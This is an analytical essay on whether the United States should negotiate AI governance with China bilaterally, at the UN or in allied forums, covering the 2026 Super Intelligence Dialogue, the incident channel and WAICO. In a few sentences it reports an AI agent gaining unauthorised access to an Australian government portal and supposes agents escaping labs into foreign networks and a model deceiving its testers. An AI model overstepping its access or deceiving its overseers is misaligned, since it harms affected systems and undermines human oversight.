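# Multilateral or bilateral: where to negotiate AI governance with China

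## The forums, who belongs to them and what they can decide

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose collection of agreements, declarations, technical standards and regular meetings through which governments try to spread the technology's benefits and limit its dangers across borders. No world authority oversees it. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) traces parts of it back to 2014, when UN delegates began to discuss autonomous weapons, and describes bodies that mostly work separately even where their subjects overlap. The United States and China are the two leading powers in AI, and a rule that either ignores will fail to cover much of the world's most capable AI.

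An American official who wants a commitment from China on AI has to decide where to negotiate it. Suppose the aim is a promise to warn other countries when an AI system causes a serious accident. The United States could ask Chinese diplomats directly, or write the promise with its allies and invite China to join afterwards. It could also propose the promise at the UN, where 193 states would have a say in the wording. The choice affects who can block the text, whether the result has legal force, and who, if anyone, will check that China keeps its word.

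### Kinds of talks and kinds of commitment

A bilateral channel is a standing arrangement for talks between two governments, here the United States and China. Their present channel on AI is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which they announced in September 2026 during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. They also agreed on an incident channel, through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. Each side published its own text. In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), American officials promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and put the exchange "in November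 2026". These differences are minor, but larger ones could arise when each side publishes its own text.

A multilateral forum, such as the UN General Assembly, is a body or meeting in which many governments take part under common rules. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI and a Chinese-led one, and each country supported the other's (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*).

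Small-group forums are multilateral forums with limited membership. They include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies; the G7, a group of large industrial democracies; the G20, which adds the big emerging economies; and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 to work together on AI governance.

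Talks also differ in who takes part. Official talks, or Track I, take place between governments. American and Chinese officials held their first on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months after the two governments recognised the need for them. Unofficial talks, or Track II, bring together experts who have no authority to commit their governments, and Track 1.5 mixes experts with officials. Meetings in these two formats can prepare a commitment, but only officials can make one. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) wanted more scientists in both, including staff from US national laboratories such as Sandia, their own employer, because technical people are better placed to spot technical problems and solutions.

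A binding commitment creates a duty under international law, while a non-binding one is only a political promise. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, produced a binding convention on AI in 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it, and Roberts and colleagues warn that states have historically been slow to ratify the Council's conventions. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states adopted in 2021. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter of those states had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice, and the rest had faced no consequences.

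The distinction between binding and voluntary rules is less clear for technical standards. Companies follow the International Organization for Standardization's AI standards voluntarily, but lawmakers can later write them into law, and some become industry practice that a firm cannot easily refuse.

Verification means checking that another party keeps its commitment. The clearest recent example of a pledge without it came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major military operations, which would be a much narrower promise. More than a week after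 the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An outsider would presumably need to see a country's command procedures, and perhaps its software, to check that it was keeping the pledge.

Some facts about Chinese AI are far easier to check. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with enough computing power can run the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, evaluated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and did not depend on Beijing for access because the weights were open. Such testing can show what a published model can do, but not how the Chinese military uses a model or what a company has kept private.

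Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no member objects, and members usually get round an objection by making the wording vaguer. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness in AI, a principle that all G20 members support. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses of facial recognition, such as real-time identification by police in public places, though with exceptions. China permits systems that recognise ethnicity, in the name of social stability. The EU and China could both endorse the principle because it committed neither to a particular policy.

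### Eight forums compared

The table lists the main forums where the official in the example could take the request. The AI summits are a series of international meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

| Forum | Is China a member? | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Yes | One vote per state; a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions; often no vote at all | Resolutions, generally non-binding on states; treaty texts, which bind only the states that ratify them |
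| UN Security Council | Yes, as a permanent member with a veto | Nine of 15 votes, and no veto from any of the five permanent members (procedural questions aside) | Resolutions, which can bind all UN members; statements |
| OECD | No | Consensus, though a member may abstain and let the others go ahead | Principles and recommendations, non-binding and open to non-members; decisions that bind members; treaties |
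| G7 | No | Consensus | Communiqués, principles and voluntary codes, all non-binding |
| G20 | Yes | Consensus | Leaders' declarations, communiqués and principles, all non-binding |
| APEC | Yes | Consensus among 21 economies | Declarations and work programmes, non-binding |
| AI summit series | No fixed membership; China attended the first summit and signed its declaration | The host negotiates a text and each government chooses whether to sign | Declarations and voluntary pledges, non-binding |
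| US-China channel | Yes, as one of two parties | Both governments must agree | Private understandings and parallel or joint statements; a treaty if both want one |

Of these bodies, only the Security Council can impose a new legal duty on a state that has not accepted that duty, and China can veto any such resolution. The United States therefore cannot use any forum in the table to bind China against its will. A majority in the General Assembly could pass a text over China's objection, and the G7 could publish one without consulting China, but neither text would commit China. The official can choose the setting in which China is most likely to agree, and how precise and public the promise will be.

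The AI summits have no consensus rule, so a government that refuses to sign a declaration does not stop the others from adopting it. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration and the United States declined.

The forums also overlap in practice. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI while both were in Shenzhen for the APEC leaders' meeting, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, due on 14 and 15 December 2026. APEC's other members had no vote on that understanding. Bilateral disputes also come up in multilateral forums. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that US export controls were damaging the prospects for global cooperation on the technology. An official who moves a request from the bilateral channel to the UN should expect the dispute over chips to come up there too.

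### Two meanings of "multilateral"

China belongs to the UN, the G20 and APEC, but not to the OECD or the G7. Advice to "go multilateral" on AI can therefore mean working in forums with China or in forums without it, and the official needs to know which the adviser means.

The United States can negotiate in a forum that includes China, or it can agree on a text with its partners and seek China's adherence later. In the first case, Chinese diplomats help to write the text, and in the G20 or APEC they can block it. In the second, American diplomats and their partners can settle the wording among themselves, but China has made no commitment until it signs, and it may resent having had no part in the drafting. The second approach has precedents for both success and failure. In 2019, G20 leaders, including Xi, endorsed AI principles that drew on a set the OECD countries had just adopted. But Roberts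 and colleagues note that states with no role in drafting Council of Europe conventions have refused to ratify them and have pressed for a UN process instead.

A forum's size is a poor guide to which of these it offers. The G20 and the G7 are both small, but only the G20 includes both the United States and China. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation on AI among like-minded economic and security allies, and narrower common ground where a broader range of countries takes part. In February 2025 they called US-China cooperation on AI "tentative and narrow", which was fair at the time. The two governments have since agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the dialogue would also involve sharing testing methods, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).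 That is more cooperation than existed in February 2025, but it is still far from deep.

### Why these two governments matter most

The leading developers of AI work under American or Chinese law. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found that American developers had built every frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data run to December 2025.

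A newer comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for models of different dates. An American closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model as of 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

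The figure was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. It also depends on what is measured. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which Raschka's method cannot count.

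Even eight months is short by the standards of diplomacy. The two governments took six months to get from recognising the need for AI talks to holding the first round in Geneva. If either country waits to discuss a dangerous capability until the other country's models have it, the discussion will probably come too late.

Chinese decisions about releasing models also matter to third countries. The most capable model that a government or company can download and run itself currently comes from China. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. Other countries have an interest in whether Chinese developers test their models before releasing them, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

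Even so, the two governments are not sufficient on their own for every purpose. Roberts and colleagues, who also see the capacity to develop and regulate AI as highly concentrated, think an agreement among China, the United States and the European Union might be enough to mitigate the key risks. This would include the EU as a regulator. On military AI, Kerry and colleagues argue that no broader consensus is possible without agreement between Washington and Beijing.

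Analysts who accept all this still disagree about where to begin. Advocates of direct talks say Washington and Beijing should settle the most dangerous questions between themselves. Supporters of the UN and other forums open to all countries argue that AI rules need the participation of the many countries the technology will affect, including China. Others want the United States to agree on rules first with like-minded governments, in bodies such as the OECD and the G7, and then try to get China to adopt them.

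## The case for talking to China directly

One argument for direct talks is that the American and Chinese governments have legal power over nearly all the companies that could build an AI model capable of catastrophic harm. Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, reasoned that such a model can do this harm anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen. Published just before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* urged the two leaders to open a narrow conversation about extreme risks, starting with how to test AI models for them. Supporters of direct talks add that officials will share some facts only in private, that two parties can agree faster than many, and that leaders can order their ministries to carry out an agreement.

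### Power, privacy and speed

In June 2026 the American government showed that it can change within days what a frontier developer offers, which neither the UN nor the G7 could have done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against sensitive questions on biology and cybersecurity. On 12 June the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable and to Mythos, the more capable model behind it, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) called the episode a "debacle" and a setback for stable American policy.

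Beijing presumably has far more power over Chinese companies' models before release than after. Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models, and anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model without the developer's knowledge, which makes the original safeguards hard to maintain. If China promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, the tests have to come before publication to do much good.

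After talks in New York in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent called the United States and China "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" and said he wanted more transparency between them, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, he said the new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.

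The argument for talking privately is that a detailed account of how to test a dangerous model can help someone misuse one. Singer thought the two sides could safely discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to provoke faults in a model so that its developer can fix them. But Singer thought they should withhold the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from models and the specialist biological information they feed into them. Singer also wanted American officials to work closely with the companies beforehand, since the companies know best which details would give away trade secrets, but to remember that the companies have their own interests.

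Some former officials value talks mainly for what Americans can learn from them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, who described dialogue as "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chu also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Such candor is awkward because Chinese officials can read the argument too, and they will probably say less if they expect the Americans to look for weaknesses.

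Privacy is a weaker reason for two-party talks than it seems, because a closed meeting of five or six allies would also be private, and American officials would tell Britain many things they would never tell China. The privacy argument is strongest for facts that directly concern the other side and would embarrass a government if made public, such as the escape of an AI agent from an American laboratory into a Chinese network.

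The claim that direct talks are faster is easier to test. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from a UN conference on AI and security, the former American official R. David Edelman doubted that international organisations could keep up with a technology that already outpaces national governments. The United States and China have sometimes moved fast. Bessent disclosed an American proposal for incident warnings on 20 September 2026, and within a week both governments announced an agreement on an incident channel. But after their first official AI talks in May 2024, they held no second round for 28 months. Two governments can agree quickly when both want to, but if either loses interest, no third party can keep the talks going.

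Leaders can set their officials to work. Ryan Hass, another former official, pointed out on the Brookings podcast that Trump and Xi announced AI talks in Beijing knowing they would meet again in September, which created an expectation of progress by then. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that China would spend the following month deciding which ministries' officials to send. Trump also has some control over American departments. Bessent had spoken openly of differences with the Commerce secretary over chip restrictions, but told CNBC in November that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne. But a leader's instruction binds officials only as long as the leader wants it to. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

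All this assumes that both governments think the danger is real. Singer argued that in 2024 only the Americans took extreme risks seriously, and that this had changed by 2026. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this announcement the turning point for official talks.

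The two governments' agreement on the dangers of AI has limits. In September, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, Trump dismissed fears of an existential threat as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Each government suspected that a slowdown would favour the other. They have found it much easier to agree that criminals and terrorists should not get powerful models.

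### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Tarun Chhabra of the Biden White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts at talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. China sent political and foreign policy officials. Accounts differ on what the meeting was meant to cover. MacCarthy and Schonander describe talks about military uses of AI, while Singer writes that the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks and the Chinese delegates wanted export controls lifted. Both accounts say the delegations were mismatched. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, and Singer writes that it made no meaningful progress.

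Hass called the episode "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which let each side arrive with its own agenda. If he is right, the problem can be fixed, because diplomats can agree on an agenda in advance. But if Chinese officials came to Geneva mainly to talk about chips, better preparation would only have revealed the disagreement sooner.

Biden and Xi had more success in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, neither government made its own restraint conditional on the other's, and diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each side thought the policy wise for its own reasons and said so at a leaders' meeting. The statement was a useful signal of intent, but it gave neither government a way to check on the other.

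The Beijing summit of May 2026 made official dialogue on AI a goal again. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, and did not mention non-state actors. The summit produced no public agenda for the talks.

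Bessent had said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. In late July the governments had still not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, though Reuters had learned that they were aiming for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The level of the Chinese delegation was also uncertain. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top committee, which would have made the talks somewhat political. A week later Quartz reported that China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks.

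The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. All three are economic officials, and neither ABC News nor China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) named any technical specialists among the participants. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese account, which Xinhua wrote, mentioned AI only in one sentence at the end and gave no details.

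Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments' texts on the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel largely match. Both governments wrote that the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both referred to the "next exchange", which suggests they counted New York as the first. But the White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it. An official who read only the American text might think the arrangement is further along than the Chinese text suggests.

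The two governments also have a small dispute about vocabulary. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Chinese officials kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless in itself, but it is a reason not to rely on either government's account of what the other has accepted.

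Both governments gave almost no details about the incident channel. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, neither text would have settled whether American officials had to report the intrusion, how soon, or to whom. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

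CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit made no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua listed that promise apart from the AI dialogue, so the governments may end up with two emergency lines and no rule about which to use when a military AI system goes wrong.

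Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that tighter American chip controls and a scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had just added to the friction between them. In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent listed the two leaders' understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements and said the AI race would not affect it.

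The Chinese account does not confirm that understanding. In Xinhua's report, which appeared in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributed that line to Xi alone and did not mention military decisions. The only agreement it reported between the two sides was on an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

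Xinhua published its report the day before Bessent's interview, so it was not a reply to him, and a short news report can leave things out. Xi's general phrase is also compatible with what Bessent described. But in 2024 both leaders affirmed the specific principle about nuclear weapons, whereas the claim about Shenzhen rests on one American official's description. The State Department would be wise to confirm the wording with Beijing before relying on it.

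It is also unclear from English-language news reports whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate session, or who attended if it did. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and either government could perhaps count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. But an hour on trade, Iran, Taiwan and AI would have left little time to compare methods of testing models.

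### How much to ask for

Supporters of direct talks disagree about what the talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, would settle for a "crisis management mechanism". The two governments would use it to define red lines, meaning acts that neither will tolerate, on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models.

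MacCarthy and Schonander think even Triolo expects too much of the next phase. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and share what they know about three dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code, that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. For each danger, the experts would compare how they test models before release and reduce the risks they find. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust.

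In a "parallel" approach, a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, each government would adopt safety measures because it thought them wise, and would never withhold them as bargaining chips. The model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

The parallel approach suits safety measures that benefit a country even if it adopts them alone. One example is testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, since the tester's own citizens could be the victims. But a country that slows its development of more capable models while the other does not may lose its lead, which is Trump's stated reason for resisting calls to slow down. Each government might accept a limit if the other did too, but each would want a binding promise and a way to check it. McGuire's goal therefore requires the sort of negotiation that MacCarthy and Schonander rule out.

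So far the governments have stayed close to the more modest proposals. The Super Intelligence Dialogue is an exchange of views, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommended in July. The incident channel is a first step towards Triolo's crisis mechanism, though without the red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned only two months earlier against hoping for such a mechanism, but the channel also fits their own proposal, which allowed for a promise to make contact when something urgent happened. Neither government has announced any limit on its own AI capabilities.

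The modest approach looks right for now, if only because the two governments have not yet said what counts as an incident. Until they can agree on that, they are not ready to negotiate a cap on capabilities. But officials risk mistaking regular meetings for progress on that harder problem while the models keep improving.

### Unofficial talks

American and Chinese experts kept talking during the 28 months when their governments held no AI dialogue. The dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing is probably the longest-running example, and had been going for seven years by July 2026. Hass and Edelman both take part. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the dialogue is based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

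The main advantage of unofficial dialogue between experts is that governments can deny any connection with the results. Experts can try out an idea that no official could safely raise, and each government can then adopt it, alter it or ignore it. Experts also have more time. Edelman observed that serving officials cannot spend 100 hours in dialogue or write 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outsiders to do it. Hass added that some meetings seem to achieve nothing while others achieve a good deal. A government that judged its own talks by one bad round, such as the one in Geneva, might give up too early.

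Other unofficial work reached conclusions close to those the governments later announced. Participants in an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone", according to the consensus published by the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to official talks seven months after the dialogue. An author at Tsinghua University's centre for security and strategy (CISS) warned that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, which is close to the reasoning behind the incident channel.

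None of this proves that the experts caused the agreements. The two governments had their own reasons, above all the abilities of Mythos, and the praise for the Brookings dialogue comes from the people who run it. Edelman says that unofficial talks can never claim better access than official ones. But because of these talks, when Washington and Beijing returned to the subject in 2026, some people on both sides had already discussed it with each other for years.

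### Chips, vague promises and absent countries

The most common worry in Washington is that China will use AI talks to win concessions on chips. The Geneva talks give some grounds for this, since Singer reports that the Chinese delegation came hoping to loosen export controls. Supporters of direct talks mostly reply that the United States should refuse to discuss relaxing its controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Singer rejects any such "chips for safety" bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep the two subjects separate, as does McGuire, who favours tighter controls and thinks they are compatible with cooperation on safety.

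Recent events support the case for direct talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Three days later, Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI's risks. This suggests that the United States does not have to relax its chip controls to get China to talk. It does not show whether China will make significant concessions while the controls remain.

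AI will be hard to keep separate from trade because the same officials have been handling both. Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during tariff negotiations. Trade negotiators exchange concessions, so an official who has just offered a lower tariff on medical devices may naturally ask for something on AI in return. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy. If they do, it could be a long time before they get to AI.

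Chinese commentators distrust American motives too. In July they said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls further (Asia Times, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander take this distrust seriously and advise American officials not to press China to give up open models. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies in the name of safety, with some justification, because the Trump administration encourages open models at home. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep Chinese access to the best American models off the agenda. Anthropic has let about 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to strengthen their defences, and Amodei turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

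A second objection is that the promises so far are too vague to be worth much. Udinmwen and Berkowitz have pointed out the gaps, and no one has answered them. Supporters can reply that some promises need little checking because each side has its own reasons to keep them. This is persuasive for nuclear weapons, because no sane government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf, whatever its rival does. It is less persuasive for ordinary military operations, where a commander who waits for human approval might lose to one who does not. Both sides would then be tempted to cheat, and the Shenzhen understanding offers no protection against that.

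The incident channel falls somewhere between these cases. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese power company. American officials would want to tell Beijing quickly that this was an accident, so that Beijing did not treat it as an attack. They would use the channel out of self-interest, though the Chinese might not believe them. Now suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that its new model has tried to deceive its testers, and no one outside has noticed. Beijing would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the United States would not know that China had withheld a warning. The channel is therefore likely to work for accidents that cross the border, but hidden ones will probably go unreported unless the two sides also agree on what they must disclose.

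Finally, direct talks leave out every other country. Edelman kept hearing this at the UN conference in Geneva, where delegates insisted that any conversation between Washington and Beijing should be part of a global one. Countries with few resources, he said, feel like "receivers, not givers" of the rules on AI. Edelman still expects the two powers to keep leading that conversation, because they have the most to gain and lose.

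Singer concedes that the United States and China cannot make AI safe by themselves, because some of the most useful precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to happen everywhere. In Singer's view, the two powers' task is to lay the foundation. In written comments quoted in the Associated Press report that ABC News carried, Chen said the incident channel sets a precedent that other countries may follow. MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue could grow into a wider network of specialist officials who meet regularly, provided it never becomes a regulator. These predictions depend on other governments being willing to build on arrangements they did not help make.

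The drawback of excluding other countries is already visible in the incident channel. Under the September texts, Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn only each other. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal in June, but Australia is not a party to the channel.

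## The case for the United Nations and other forums open to all

Supporters of the United Nations want to close gaps like Australia's absence from the incident channel. An agreement between the United States and China leaves most of the people at risk from AI with no say in the rules. When it announced its first worldwide meeting on AI governance, the United Nations (2026) wrote that no country could address AI's opportunities or risks alone.

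Supporters argue that rules made by two governments would lack legitimacy. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, promising in September 2025 that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI". Excluding countries also creates a practical problem, because governments tend to resist rules they had no part in writing, as some have with the Council of Europe's conventions.

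A two-party agreement also has limited reach. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, points out that capable AI systems now run on consumer hardware, and that small groups can pose threats that once required a state. Suppose a criminal gang downloads an open Chinese model and runs it in a third country. American and Chinese police have no authority there, so only that country's government can act. The UN is the one place where diplomats can ask all such governments at once to act, though they cannot compel them to.

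For many governments, however, the main problem with AI is that they have little of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's new scientific panel on AI showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. In consultations before the UN's July 2026 meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. The term covers the training, equipment and institutions a country needs to develop, use and regulate AI. Most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

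An American official who brings a safety request to the UN should expect other governments to ask for something in return, probably training or computing power.

### What developing countries and UN officials want

In its statement to the July meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, asked governments to carry out the promises they had already made, with financing and measurable progress. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had similarly asked the UN in September 2025 to address disparities in infrastructure and technical skills.

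These governments also want to help write the rules. The African Union declared in 2022 that Africans should set out their own philosophy, ethics and policies for AI, according to Turobov. In 2024 it asked for global arrangements that reflect the views of developing countries. Many governments insisted on their sovereignty when the UN was setting up its new AI bodies, and wanted states to influence the scientific panel. Many Western governments preferred a panel of independent experts chosen on merit. CSIS saw a risk that undemocratic governments would use the sovereignty argument to influence the panel's work.

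UN officials have larger ambitions. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the July meeting, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment" (IT-Online, 2026), a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. In Geneva, Guterres called for a global governance system for AI, guaranteed access for developing countries, and data centres that run entirely on renewable energy by 2030.

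### Beijing's version

Chinese officials use much of the same language but add complaints about American policy. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the secretary-general within a week.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, claims equal rights to develop and use AI for all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", which presumably means American-led coalitions and export controls. It also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Some of the text would suit Washington. It calls for countries to work together to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing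 AI, which is close to what Bessent wanted from direct talks in 2026.

Beijing went into more detail in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI Action Plan. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance and supports both of its new AI bodies. Most of the plan is about economic development. It asks the leading AI countries to help developing ones build infrastructure, set up joint laboratories and train people. It also proposes platforms through which countries could recognise each other's safety assessments, an idea that American and Chinese testers could usefully discuss in bilateral talks.

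At the same conference, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres in attendance, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no Western country. Ten of the 29 were African, by the count in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That is under a fifth of Africa's states, and experts at a Brookings discussion a week after the signing remarked on how few had joined.

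Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes how WAICO will work. It deals only with civilian AI, and any state may apply to join. Its decision-making council, where every member has a seat, must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 could then pass a decision. China has no veto under these rules. Magliveras nevertheless calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, and thinks it could produce legally binding principles without a further treaty.

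The WAICO agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China had become the first to ratify, WAICO now had 38 founding members, and work to get it running was under way. The low threshold should let WAICO start early. But if only three states ratified, two of them could hold a meeting and take decisions in the name of a world organization.

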